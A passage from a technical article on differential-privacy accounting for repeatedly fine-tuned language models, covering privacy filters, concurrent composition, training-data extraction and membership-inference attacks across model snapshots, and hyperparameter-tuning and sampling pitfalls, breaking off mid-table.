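Individual privacy losses must stay private because they depend on what the records contain. If an employee published a list of tickets that had used up their budgets, readers would learn which ones the model predicted poorly. A ticket with a pasted code would be more likely to appear on the list than one about a common refund problem. The firm can tell a customer her own total without revealing more about anyone else, since that total depends only on her data and on outputs already released. But if the team used the number of dropped tickets to decide when to stop training, that decision would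 use private information that the guarantee doesn't cover.

### When exact accounting fails

Numerical accountants usually give a lower total than zCDP or Rényi accounting. However, in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, first posted in February 2026, Regehr, Hu and colleagues proved that what they call the natural filter does not generally keep the total within the budget. This filter adds each run's full loss distribution to the account as the team chooses the run, and stops before the exact total exceeds the budget.

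The password survey can illustrate the problem. Each customer gives her true answer with probability 3/4. Suppose the budget is ε = ln 8, or about 2.1, with δ = 1/16. After one survey question, the analyst may choose between two further mechanisms:

- She can ask the same question again, with fresh coin tosses. Two truthful answers have probability 9/16 under the true dataset and 1/16 under the other, and 9/16 − 8 × 1/16 = 1/16, which is exactly the permitted δ.
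- She can hold a draw that reveals the truth with probability 1/16 and otherwise reveals nothing. This also uses exactly the permitted δ.

The natural filter accepts either choice. Suppose the analyst asks again if the first answer is yes and holds the draw if it is no. Consider the event that the analyst gets two yeses, or a no followed by a draw revealing that the customer shared her password. The probability of this event is 9/16 + 1/4 × 1/16 = 37/64 if the customer shared it and 1/16 if she did not. The required δ is therefore 37/64 − 8/16 = 5/64, a quarter more than the budget allows.

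Choosing between the second question and the draw according to the first answer reveals more than either fixed plan, because the question is more useful after a yes and the draw is more useful after a no. Regehr and colleagues show that, apart from some unusual mechanisms, the natural filter works for every budget only if all the permitted mechanisms and their combinations can be ranked from least to most revealing, meaning that no two of their trade-off functions cross.

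| Permitted mechanisms | Budget | Is the natural filter always valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, described by μ | Any | Yes |
| (0, δ) | Any | Yes |
| Pure, at most two | Any | Yes |
| Pure, three or more | Any | No |
| (ε, δ) | (ε, δ) | No |
| Any | μ-GDP | No |

They also limit how far the true ε and δ can exceed the budget. For k mechanisms that leak equally in both directions between the two datasets, the excess is a factor that grows only with the logarithm of k, though it also depends on ε and δ. The proof leaves the constants unoptimised, so a firm can't use the bound as a practical correction. The result doesn't cover DP-SGD with random sampling, which leaks differently in the two directions when neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record.

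### What a team with a numerical accountant can do

A schedule fixed in advance avoids the problem. The team can enter the largest run it might want each week into the accountant. The resulting total still holds if the team later skips a run, shortens it or adds more noise, because each actual run is no more revealing than the planned one, whatever the earlier snapshots showed. However, the team can't transfer unused budget to a later week.

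If the team wants to choose freely, it can use a Rényi filter. In the earlier example of a million tickets, Rényi accounting doubled ε after one epoch but raised it by only about 7% after 100, so the flexibility increases ε only slightly over a long period.

A filter based on μ is also valid, but it works poorly with random sampling. Regehr and colleagues point out that the smallest μ that gives a strict guarantee for one sampled step is 1/σ, however small the sampling rate. The strict μ therefore doesn't reflect any of the privacy benefit of sampling. The central limit estimate reflects that benefit, but it isn't safe to use in a filter.

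Regehr and colleagues propose a filter that combines exact accounting with adaptive choices by updating the remaining budget instead of a running total. After each mechanism runs, the filter sets the new budget to the largest Gaussian budget that stays within the old one when combined with that mechanism's exact loss. When the budget is large and is spent on many small pure-DP mechanisms, this filter allows about 57% more mechanisms than the ordinary μ filter, and nearly as many as a plan fixed in advance. They expect similar filters to be possible for private machine learning.

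### Two teams on the same tickets

Suppose one team fine-tunes the support assistant while another trains a model to sort tickets by urgency, and each team adjusts its own run after seeing the other's intermediate snapshots. Ordinary adaptive composition doesn't directly cover this case because it assumes that each mechanism finishes before the next one starts.

Treating each training step as a separate mechanism would solve this for DP-SGD, which adds fresh noise at every step, but not for methods like DP-FTRL, where noise in one step partly cancels noise in another. A run of such a method is an interactive mechanism, which gives several outputs and keeps hidden information between them.

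In *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021), Vadhan and Wang proved that interleaving pure differentially private mechanisms doesn't weaken the optimal composition theorem. For positive δ, their bound was worse than basic composition. *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (2022) and later work by Vadhan and Zhang closed this gap and extended the result to Rényi guarantees at a fixed order and to trade-off functions. If the parameters are fixed, a numerical accountant can therefore give the same total whether two runs happen at the same time or one after the other.

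In *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*, Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023) cover teams that also choose their privacy parameters along the way. They proved that any filter or odometer that is valid for non-interactive mechanisms remains valid when analysts start interactive mechanisms at any time and interleave them. The result holds for all three kinds of guarantee.

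The two teams still need a shared account and independent noise. If each had its own budget of ρ = 1, the total for tickets used by both could reach 2, which raises ε from 7.8 to 11.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The teams must also reserve each run's budget before the run starts. After week 2 in the earlier example, 0.40 was left. If both teams had checked the account then and each had started a run with ρ = 0.40, the total would have reached 1.40, although either run alone would have stayed within budget.

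## What can leak without being entered in the account?

Even a shared account with properly reserved budgets covers only what the teams enter in it. Some uses of the tickets are easy to leave out because they happened before private training began or don't look like training.

### A starting model that has already seen the tickets

Suppose the firm fine-tuned its support assistant without differential privacy for a year and then switched to private training. The first private run starts from a snapshot that may already have memorised the recovery code. Nobody can prove a finite ε for non-private training, so the composition rules give no finite total for any ticket used in that first year, however much noise the later runs add. Tickets that arrived after the last non-private run keep their guarantee because they did not influence the starting snapshot.

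The theorem for the private run still holds for the old ticket, but it no longer helps the customer. It compares a run that includes her ticket with one that leaves it out, and both start from the same weights. If an attacker can already extract the code from those weights, the attacker can get it either way. In the extraction bound, the starting model is part of the attacker's prior knowledge, so κ is close to 1.

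A base model from another company can also leak data that the fine-tuning account doesn't cover. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) describes a hypothetical company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' private messages with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹². A user, Peter W., types the start of a sentence about his own phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company replies that its guarantee is intact, since GPT-2 learned the number from a document he had submitted to the government years earlier. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 does reproduce his number.

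He had published the number himself, but GPT-2's training data also included a chat log of several thousand messages about sensitive political topics, whose participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded them. In another reported case, a programmer accidentally uploaded the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet. The coding assistant Copilot memorised the key, and another user withdrew the money.

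Tramèr and colleagues argue that training on published data can cause harm beyond that of publishing it, because a model can spread the information far beyond its original context. They compare this to compiling a stranger's scattered personal details, which does harm even if each was already online. They call this a moral argument, and it doesn't challenge the mathematics of private fine-tuning. But it shows that a firm should say which data its guarantee covers instead of simply calling the model private.

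One suggested remedy is to pretrain on carefully selected data, or on data whose owners have agreed to this use. Another is to pretrain privately, but this lowers accuracy a lot. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, the reported accuracy for private training from scratch is about 39% at ε = 8. A model first pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1, but that ε didn't cover the web images.

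*VaultGemma* describes a language model that Google pretrained with differential privacy. Given 50 tokens from each of about a million passages in its training data, the model never reproduced the next 50, even allowing for edits of up to 10%. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some of the continuations.

### Old secrets that later training revives

The firm might hope that, after months of further training, no one can extract what the model memorised in the ordinary runs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sleeping Secrets* with names and email addresses from the Enron emails. They took six models, with 0.1 to 4 billion weights, that had memorised the addresses and trained them on Wikipedia text until they gave fewer of the addresses on request.

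The attacker in this experiment has only the later model, including its weights, and no genuine addresses. He works in three steps:

1. He asks the model for people's addresses and collects several answers to each question.
2. He keeps the 50 answers to which the model assigns the highest probability, without knowing whether any are correct.
3. He fine-tunes the model on those answers with LoRA.

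The fine-tuning raised the number of correct addresses in all six models, by 6 to 21 out of 100. Li and colleagues applied the same LoRA corrections to a matched model that had never seen the 100 addresses, to check whether the fine-tuning had revived old knowledge or merely taught the usual form of an address. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Medium.

| Model | Correct before the attack | After training on 50 random answers | After training on the 50 likeliest answers |
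|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen the addresses | 42% | 53% | 63% |
| Had never seen them | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The attack brought no improvement on the second model, so the improvement depended on the earlier exposure. The attack also raised the rate to 57% when the attacker asked only about people who appeared in neither the memorised data nor the test.

Email addresses follow patterns, as the 13% for the second model shows. The attack became much weaker when Li and colleagues replaced the addresses with arbitrary pairings, so the random recovery code is probably less exposed to it than a customer's email address would be. The attack also recovered almost nothing extra when they used a method designed to make the model unlearn the specific addresses.

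If the earlier training was private, post-processing limits how much the attacker can revive this way, because he generates, ranks and trains on answers without using the tickets again. He can raise an ordinary prompt's chance of success, but only up to the original snapshot's bound of 1 − f(κ).

Ordinary training, without differential privacy, sets no guaranteed limit on how much a model can leak about its training data. A test that extracts nothing from today's snapshot is therefore weak evidence about next month's, and adding noise to next month's run protects only the tickets used in that run. Restarting from a base model that never saw the old tickets would protect them in new snapshots but not in existing ones.

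### Trial runs that nobody kept

Before deploying a snapshot, a team may try ten learning rates and keep the result that answers test questions best. That choice depends on the tickets, so the chosen snapshot can reveal more than a single run would, even if nobody outside the firm sees the other nine. If each trial has the same ε, reporting that ε for the snapshot can omit the leakage from choosing among them.

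Papernot and Steinke give an example in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) of a classifier trained without differential privacy on 40 data points. Adding eight outliers changed which value of one setting gave the best accuracy. Anyone who learned the chosen value could therefore infer whether the outliers were in the data, without seeing the classifier.

Making each trial ε-differentially private limits this leakage, but the privacy loss from keeping the best of m trials can still reach mε. Suppose a trial can either succeed or fail, and including the customer's ticket makes failure e^ε times as likely. The best of ten trials is a failure only if all ten fail, which is e^(10ε) times as likely with the ticket as without it.

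Papernot and Steinke avoid this by drawing the number of trials at random from a chosen distribution. Each trial uses a setting picked at random from a fixed list, and the program releases only the best result. A failure then reveals much less, because it may just mean that there was only one trial. For pure differential privacy, the total is 3ε if the number of trials follows a geometric distribution, as earlier work had shown, and 2ε if it follows a logarithmic one, regardless of the average number of trials.

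For Gaussian noise, the cost grows slowly with the average. Suppose each trial satisfies zCDP with ρ = 0.1. Their theorem and the usual conversion give these totals at δ = 10⁻⁶:

| Procedure | Total ε |
|---|---|
| One run, no tuning | 2.5 |
| Best of a random number of trials, ten on average | 3.7 |
| Ten trials, all counted by composition | 8.4 |

The second row uses the logarithmic distribution, which would make the program stop after one trial 27% of the time. Papernot and Steinke found this to be a practical obstacle. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the best balance of accuracy and privacy came from a Poisson distribution, which rarely gives very small numbers when its average is ten.

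The theorem doesn't cover a team that looks at the first few results and then narrows its search. That team has to add up the privacy loss from every trial by composition, for example with a privacy filter.

Scores computed on the training tickets use more of those tickets' privacy budget. Scores computed on separate tickets don't, but the choice then depends on the separate tickets, which need their own protection. The same applies when a team uses private tickets to pick the best checkpoint from a single run. Picking with public test questions uses no more budget, because DP-SGD's guarantee already covers the weights at every step and the choice is only post-processing.

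A discarded run adds no privacy loss if it influenced no later decision. If a power cut ends a run and nobody looks at the partial result, the released snapshots reveal no more than if the run had never started. The firm should still record the run, because someone may later want to reuse its weights.

Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, use less of the privacy budget by running the tuning trials on a random subset of the private data and extrapolating the best settings to the full dataset. In their experiments, this consistently gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy than Papernot and Steinke's method. Tuning on public text uses none of the budget, but the best settings for public text may not suit support tickets.

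### Shuffled batches

The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes that each record enters each batch independently with probability q. This is called Poisson sampling, and it is awkward in practice because the batch size varies and the program needs fast access to the whole dataset. Many programs instead shuffle the data and split it into equal-sized batches, but their developers often still report the ε for Poisson sampling.

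In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) calculated how much ε can be understated when training shuffles the data but the accounting assumes Poisson sampling. For one epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶ and σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Using a fixed, public data order gives almost exactly the same ε as shuffling. With σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

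Shuffling hides a ticket less well than Poisson sampling, under which the other tickets' places reveal nothing about hers, because shuffled batches have a fixed size. Suppose the customer's ticket moves its batch's sum by +1 and every other ticket moves its batch's sum by −1. In batches of 100, the sum without noise is −98 in the batch with her ticket and −100 in all the others. If the program replaces her ticket with a blank that adds nothing, the sum there is −99. In both cases, the difference from −100 helps the attacker find the batch to examine, which removes much of the uncertainty that random sampling is supposed to create.

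These figures are for a worst case, but trained networks can also leak more than the reported ε. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) audited image classifiers trained with shuffling and found leakage of up to four times the reported ε. For one network with a reported ε of 1, the audited lower bound on ε was 3.46 with batches of 100 examples and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. The larger gaps between audited and reported ε required small batches and an attacker able to insert artificial gradients.

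Some programs divide the data into batches first and then shuffle only the order of the batches, which can leak more than the reported ε indicates. With a reported ε of 0.1, the measured lower bound on the actual ε was 1.0. Annamalai and colleagues found this or a similar shortcut in 2.6% of the public repositories of non-private training code they examined.

No one has yet found a tight way to calculate ε for shuffled DP-SGD. A firm that has already shuffled its data can safely report the ε for a fixed order, because shuffling never weakens a guarantee, but that figure can be much higher than the true ε. In the earlier example of a million tickets with σ = 1, one epoch a week has a μ of about 0.09 with Poisson sampling and 1 with a fixed order. After a year, the ceiling on extracting the recovery code is about six in a billion in the first case and 80% in the second. The true ceiling for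 shuffling may be much lower than 80%, but the firm couldn't prove it.

For new runs, the firm can change the sampling instead. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) makes Poisson sampling practical by setting a maximum batch size. Their program fills small batches with dummy examples that have no effect and randomly drops examples from batches that are too large. A small correction to the accounting covers the dropped examples. At the same noise level, models trained this way were about as accurate as models trained with shuffling. VaultGemma used this method, and dummy examples made up less than 2% of its batches.

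Another remedy keeps the convenience of shuffling, which uses every ticket once per epoch. In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024), the program puts each ticket into one randomly chosen batch, independently of the other tickets. The batch sizes vary slightly, so someone who knows where all the other tickets are can no longer work out which batch holds hers. At practical settings, the privacy guarantee is similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling.

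Che and Xu (2026) prove in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* that reusing the Poisson formulas for this method is only sometimes safe. Rényi accounting with these formulas at whole-number orders of 2 or more gives a valid bound when the second dataset lacks the ticket. Entering the Poisson loss distribution into a numerical accountant and composing many runs isn't valid in general, because the Poisson curve understates the leakage in one range and composition uses the whole curve. The firm can instead use an accountant built for this kind of sampling, such as the one in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*, and compose its output across runs.

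### The list of possible answers

The second team in the running example trains a model to sort tickets. Suppose it builds the list of categories from the tickets, and one week a single customer reports a battery fire. The new snapshot has a "battery fire" category only because of that ticket. Anyone who sees the list knows that such a ticket was in the data, even if the team trained the weights with a lot of noise.

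*Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning* (Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues, 2024) shows that taking a classifier's list of possible labels directly from private data breaks the formal guarantee completely. For example, suppose a medical classifier can output "Type 2" only if one particular patient is in the training data. The probability that the label is on the list is 1 with the patient and 0 without, so no δ below 1 is valid at any ε. The problem matters most for models that keep learning from new data, because new labels keep appearing. Earlier work on private continual learning had overlooked it, perhaps because standard tests use a fixed list of labels.

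In the first of two proposed remedies, the team uses part of its privacy budget to choose the labels, which leaves less for training the weights. Differential privacy then limits the chance that a rare label is released. If only one ticket has the label, that chance is at most δ, because it would be zero without the ticket. Each additional ticket with the label can at most multiply the chance by e^ε and then add δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ set aside for labels, at least 12 tickets must have a label before its release can be more likely than not.

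The second remedy is to start from a large public list of labels that doesn't depend on the tickets. If a ticket's label isn't on the list, the team can map it to a related label or drop the ticket. This uses no privacy budget, but the model can't learn a new category until someone adds it to the list for reasons unrelated to the private data.

A support assistant that writes free text has a similar list, its vocabulary of tokens. If the firm added frequent strings from its tickets to the vocabulary, the new entries could reveal what customers had written. VaultGemma uses the vocabulary of earlier Gemma models. Google built that vocabulary without differential privacy, so VaultGemma's ε covers the training of the weights but not the choice of vocabulary. But the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a ten-digit code could not become a vocabulary entry.

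### Whether a ticket exists, or what it says

A firm that has recorded everything correctly can still misread ε if it assumes the wrong definition of neighbouring datasets. Most software for private training, including the Opacus library, calculates ε for adding or removing one record. This ε limits what an attacker can learn about whether a customer's ticket was in the data. Often the attacker already knows that it was and wants to learn what it said. The relevant comparison is then between two datasets that differ only in that ticket's contents.

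The difference is largest when the two versions push the weights in opposite directions. After clipping, one can move the sum of the gradients by C and the other by −C, a gap of 2C, whereas adding or removing a ticket moves the sum by at most C. In the simplest case, where every step uses every ticket, μ doubles. Suppose a ticket contains the answer to a yes-or-no question about the customer's health, and both answers are equally likely. If a firm computes μ = 1 for adding or removing a ticket and uses it as the limit on telling the two answers apart, it will conclude that an attacker can guess correctly at most 69% of the time, but the true limit is 84%.

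The general conversion from a guarantee for adding or removing a ticket to one for replacing a ticket doubles ε and multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε. For example, a run with μ = 1 has ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for adding or removing a ticket. The conversion gives ε ≈ 8.8 for replacing one, but δ rises to about 8 × 10⁻⁴. At the original δ, the exact ε for replacement is about 10.

In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gap appears in trained models. They fine-tuned the last layer of a pretrained image network on 500 pictures. For each audit, they trained 2,500 models, half with one version of a chosen record and half with another. The measured leakage exceeded the ε for adding or removing a record but stayed within the ε for replacing one. They found the same with a simple text classifier trained on 5,000 examples.

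The strongest attacks inserted artificial gradients. Leakage also exceeded the add-or-remove ε in some fine-tuning tests where the attacker could only change an input record, mainly when each batch contained a large share of the data. With this weaker attack, leakage did not exceed ε in networks trained from scratch. Pradhan and colleagues recommend calculating the replacement guarantee directly with a numerical accountant, because this gives a lower ε than the general conversion.

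The ceilings for the recovery code don't need this correction. Their proof compares a run with the ticket to one without it, and κ already describes an attacker who knows the ticket exists but not which code it contains.

### What a complete record contains

Google's VaultGemma report is a useful template for such a record. It states the privacy unit, the sampling method, the definition of neighbouring datasets, the accounting software and the main training settings, and discloses that the vocabulary is not private. The report calculates ε from the settings of the final run. The team chose those settings using many smaller runs, including runs at seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise. If those runs used the same data, ε doesn't cover their influence on the final model.

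For a model that a firm fine-tunes repeatedly, a complete record has to contain:

- the base model, what is known about its training data, and every earlier snapshot from which a run started;
- every run without differential privacy, with the records it used;
- for each private run, the records it could draw on, the privacy unit, the limit on records per person and the definition of neighbouring datasets;
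- the noise, clipping norm, number of steps and sampling method that the program actually used, with the version of the code;
- the full privacy curve or loss distribution, and the accountant that produced it;
- every trial and discarded run, the rule for choosing the number of trials, and the data used to compare them;
- everything else that someone chose by looking at private data, such as labels, vocabulary and filters;
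- every snapshot released, with its date and the people or systems that received it.

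## Does it matter whether an attacker sees every version or only the latest?

The last item in that record, the list of released snapshots and their recipients, does not change the total ε, because composition already assumes the attacker has every snapshot and saw the noisy gradient at every step. A real attacker may have two snapshots of the support assistant, or only today's. Experiments show that the snapshots he has affect how much he can learn, but for language models nobody has used this difference to prove a smaller ε.

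### Comparing two snapshots

A snapshot made before a ticket arrived adds nothing to that ticket's total privacy loss, but it can still help an attacker. A real attacker, unlike the one in the definition, doesn't know every other ticket, and he can use an older snapshot to see how the model behaved without the new tickets.

Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, illustrate this with averages. Suppose the firm publishes the average length of 1,000 tickets and, a week later, the average for those tickets plus ten new ones. Neither average alone reveals much about a single ticket, but an attacker who has both can multiply each by its number of tickets and subtract to get the exact total length of the ten new ones. One unusual ticket stands out far more among ten than among a thousand.

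Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, had already applied the same idea to small language models. They trained one network on Reddit comments and another on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. Their attack scores a phrase by adding up how much each token's probability rose from the first network to the second. A search then builds the highest-scoring phrases token by token. When the search started from the word "Turkey", its second result was "Turkey searched an American plane", which occurred six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. When they searched the second network alone, the phrase was not among the top 10,000 results.

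The researchers also planted five-word phrases and recovered some that made up only one in a million training tokens, without knowing any of the words in advance. When they retrained the network from scratch, mixing harmless new text into the same update did not hide the phrases. The phrases were easier to find when the researchers continued training the old network on the new text alone, which is closer to what the firm does every week.

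Deleting data can help an attacker who kept an old snapshot. If the firm removes the recovery-code ticket and retrains, the attacker can look for phrases that are less probable under the new model. Under private training, this doesn't raise the upper bound on extraction, but it makes what the old snapshot already leaked easier to find.

The attack worked much less well when the attacker lacked the snapshot taken just after the model was trained on the secret. In one test, a planted phrase scored 3.27 out of 5 immediately after the update that included it, but 0.26 after another round of training on other text. A low score doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the phrase, since Li and colleagues recovered email addresses that the model seemed to have forgotten after later training.

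Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also tested differential privacy on a network whose training text contained 50 copies of a planted phrase. The phrase's score fell from 3.94 to 0.0005 at ε = 5 and to 0.002 at ε = 111. But the network's next-word prediction accuracy also fell, from about 23% to 12–13%, and the network mostly produced very common words. This result is weak evidence that differential privacy protects a useful model, as are the results for the least accurate models in Noor and colleagues' experiment.

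The attack uses the probability of every possible next token from both models, and it recovered less when the newer model returned only its few most likely tokens. A chat assistant that returns only text reveals even less.

### The base model is also an earlier version

A firm that fine-tunes a public model can't keep the first version secret, because anyone can download it. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that generates text while amplifying the difference between the base model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's. It starts from empty or meaningless openings such as "The", so the attacker needn't know what the fine-tuning was about. In 16 of 20 combinations of model and topic, the attack recovered specific names, numbers or procedures from the fine-tuning data. The models had 1 to 32 billion weights. The facts came from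 large sets of documents written to teach them, so the results are weak evidence of whether the attack could recover a code from a single ticket.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version to search public text for documents that would push the first set of weights towards the second. A news classifier trained on the selected documents was right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real data. The method gives the attacker a substitute for the private dataset but none of its actual text.

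Access to the base model doesn't raise ε, because DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any starting weights, even ones the attacker knows.

### Detecting a record across several updates

Jagielski and colleagues studied membership inference by an attacker who can query a model before and after an update. The attack computes a record's loss under both versions and takes the difference or the ratio. The exact losses matter because, as they proved under mild assumptions, an attacker who learns only whether each version classified the record correctly gains nothing from the older version.

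Seeing the earlier version as well as the updated one helped the attacker a lot when exact losses were available. After a small image classifier was updated with ten new pictures of clothing, the attack told new training pictures from unseen ones with 79% accuracy, compared with 52% for attacks on the updated model alone. In a test with film reviews and a fine-tuned text classifier, the attack was 63% accurate, while attacks on the updated model alone did no better than chance.

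A series of snapshots can also reveal when a record was added. After eight updates to another image classifier, the attack was 38% accurate at determining whether a picture was new and, if so, which update had added it. Random guessing would be about 6% accurate. If a clinic updates its model every month, such an attack could reveal roughly when a patient fell ill.

The leakage also depended on how the researchers updated the model. When the new batch was small, training on it alone usually leaked more than training on old and new data together. With large batches, it could leak less.

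Jagielski and colleagues then used the attack to audit DP-SGD over a single update of 100 pictures. When the update used only the new pictures, several of the proved values of ε were only 2.0 to 3.6 times the measured lower bounds, compared with five to ten times in earlier audits of single models. When the update used all the data, the measured lower bound was zero, but they caution that this is not good evidence of safety. The 400 guesses behind each bound came from only 20 trained models and may not have been independent, so the true confidence could be below the stated 98%.

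### Which snapshots matter most

Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, worked out the best possible attack for a simple case. A company collects data in batches of n records and publishes the average of everything so far after each batch. The attacker wants to know whether a particular record was in batch τ. He can compute the average of that batch alone as

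τ × (average after batch τ) − (τ − 1) × (average after batch τ − 1).

Michel and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data, an attacker testing for a record can ignore every release except those needed to isolate the batch that would contain it. The best test compares how likely the published averages are with and without the record, and everything outside that batch cancels out. They call this the isolation property.

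The advantage of an attacker with the right pair of averages over one who sees only the latest therefore grows with time. For batches of ten and a record five standard deviations from the mean, their formulas give the first attacker a detection rate of about 22% at a 1% false-positive rate, however many batches follow. An attacker who has only the average after ten batches detects the record about 3% of the time.

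If the record appears in several batches, each batch provides evidence, and the attacker adds the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. A ticket that stays in the firm's training data for 12 weeks would give the attacker 12 separate pieces of evidence. This is the practical counterpart of the composition rule, under which the total μ grows with the square root of the number of runs.

### Auditing a sequence of private snapshots

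Michel and colleagues extended the test to DP-SGD by treating the change in weights between two snapshots like the average of a batch. They audited a simple classifier of clothing pictures, trained for a total of 2,500 steps. They divided the data into two, five or ten separate parts, trained on each part in turn and released a snapshot after each. The proven guarantee was ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁴ regardless of the number of snapshots, because each picture belonged to only one part.

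The canary was a real picture, chosen from 1,000 candidates because it had the most unusual gradient. It was either included in one phase of training or left out, and the whole procedure was repeated 1,900 times. As the number of snapshots rose, the lower bound on ε stayed above zero only for the attack that used the weights of the snapshots before and after that phase.

The next table gives the measured lower bounds with five snapshots.

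| What the attacker uses | Proved ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of successive snapshots, phase known | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Weights of successive snapshots, phase unknown | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Losses before and after the phase | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Outputs of the final model only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The contrast between 0.49 and zero overstates the value of seeing several snapshots, because the strongest attack also used the weights, while the attack on the final model used only its outputs. The two attacks that used only outputs differed by 0.10 at ε = 8. The canary was in the last of the five phases, so no later training could have covered its trace. The attacker with only the final model was at a disadvantage because he lacked the snapshot before it.

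The attacker did only slightly worse without knowing the training phase, so a firm gains little by hiding when a ticket entered training. The phase had a larger effect, and canaries in later phases gave higher lower bounds on privacy loss. Michel and colleagues suggest that a record's trace is clearest once the model has moved away from its starting point and ordinary gradients have become small.

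The best measured value was only a sixteenth of the proved ε. Jagielski and colleagues came much closer on the same kind of pictures, but the two audits differed in batch size, length of training and choice of canary, so the reason for the difference is unclear. In a second experiment, Michel and colleagues first trained on public data and then released a snapshot after each of ten private steps. Their attack again did better than the other attacks on the clothing pictures, but on two other datasets it sometimes only matched them.

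### An attacker with only the newest snapshot

In the hidden-state setting, nobody outside the firm can see the earlier snapshots, so the true privacy loss may be smaller than the bound from composition. The main idea for proving a tighter bound, privacy amplification by iteration, dates from 2018.

Suppose the model has a single weight. One step uses the recovery-code ticket and the next 99 don't, but every step adds noise with standard deviation σ. Let one unit be the most that the ticket can move the weight. An attacker who sees every step can study the one that used the ticket, which has μ = 1/σ. An attacker who sees only the final weight sees the ticket's effect mixed with the noise from all 100 steps. If the later steps leave that effect unchanged, it is still one unit, but the combined noise has a standard deviation of 10σ, so μ is only 0.1/σ.

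The later steps must add noise for this to work. These theorems give the firm no credit for ordinary fine-tuning after a private run.

The loss function determines whether later training steps leave the ticket's effect unchanged. That effect is the difference between two copies of the model, one trained with the ticket and one without, that go through the same later steps. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, and its slope changes gradually, a small enough training step never moves the copies further apart. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, each such step brings them closer together.

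A language model's loss has many valleys and ridges. Two copies of the model on either side of a ridge can end up in different valleys, so later training can magnify a tiny initial difference between them. Later training also magnifies the noise from the step that used the ticket, but the noise from later steps becomes small by comparison and hides less of the difference. The table shows this effect for the single weight, with σ = 1. An attacker who sees every step has μ = 1 in all four cases.

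| Effect of each later step on the gap between the copies | μ from the final weight alone |
|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 10% | 0.00001 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 0.1 |
| Widens it by 10% | 0.42 |
| Doubles it | 0.87 |

If a ticket stays in use, convexity alone isn't enough to stop μ from growing. Suppose every step uses the ticket and pushes the weight in the same direction. If each step also shrinks existing gaps by 10%, μ levels off at about 4.4 however long training lasts. If gaps stay the same size, the ticket's effect grows in proportion to the number of steps T and the noise grows in proportion to √T, so μ grows as √T, which is exactly what composition gives. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) shows that when every step uses all the data, hiding the earlier steps does not improve the general guarantee.

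Some theorems give a better bound than composition. Under assumptions such as strong convexity and smoothness, the privacy loss approaches a constant as training continues, whereas the composed total keeps rising. Nobody has shown that a language model's loss function satisfies such assumptions.

### Estimating the leakage of the final model

Steinke and colleagues propose a heuristic, not a proven bound, for the case where an attacker sees only the final model. They calculate ε as if the loss were linear, which would keep each training example's gradient the same throughout training. No real model has a linear loss, because such a loss has no minimum and training would never settle. They chose a linear loss because known attacks work best when the canary's gradient is constant and unrelated to the other gradients.

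Under this assumption, the final weights are the starting weights plus a sum of gradients and noise. Along the ticket's direction, after scaling and removing everything the attacker already knows, he has to distinguish two distributions:

- without the ticket, N(0, σ²T);
- with the ticket, Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T).

The binomial term is the number of the T batches that contained the ticket, where each batch includes it with probability q. An attacker who sees every step can give more weight to the steps that probably used the ticket, while one who sees only the final weights gets just the sum of all T steps.

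When q is small and T is large, the heuristic gives μ ≈ q√T/σ. The central limit estimate for an attacker who sees every step is about 1.3 times as large at σ = 1 and about 3.7 times as large at σ = 0.5, so hiding the steps matters most when each step has little noise.

In the earlier example of a million tickets and 100 epochs, ε was 4.62 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The heuristic gives about 3.4. If the firm spread those epochs over 100 weekly runs and an attacker saw only the last snapshot, the heuristic's estimate would be the same.

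In audits, no standard attack measured more leakage than the heuristic predicted. Steinke and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 on chat dialogues at three batch sizes, using tokens that never occurred in the dialogues as canaries.

| Batch size | Composed ε | Heuristic ε | Measured ε | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 24.3 |
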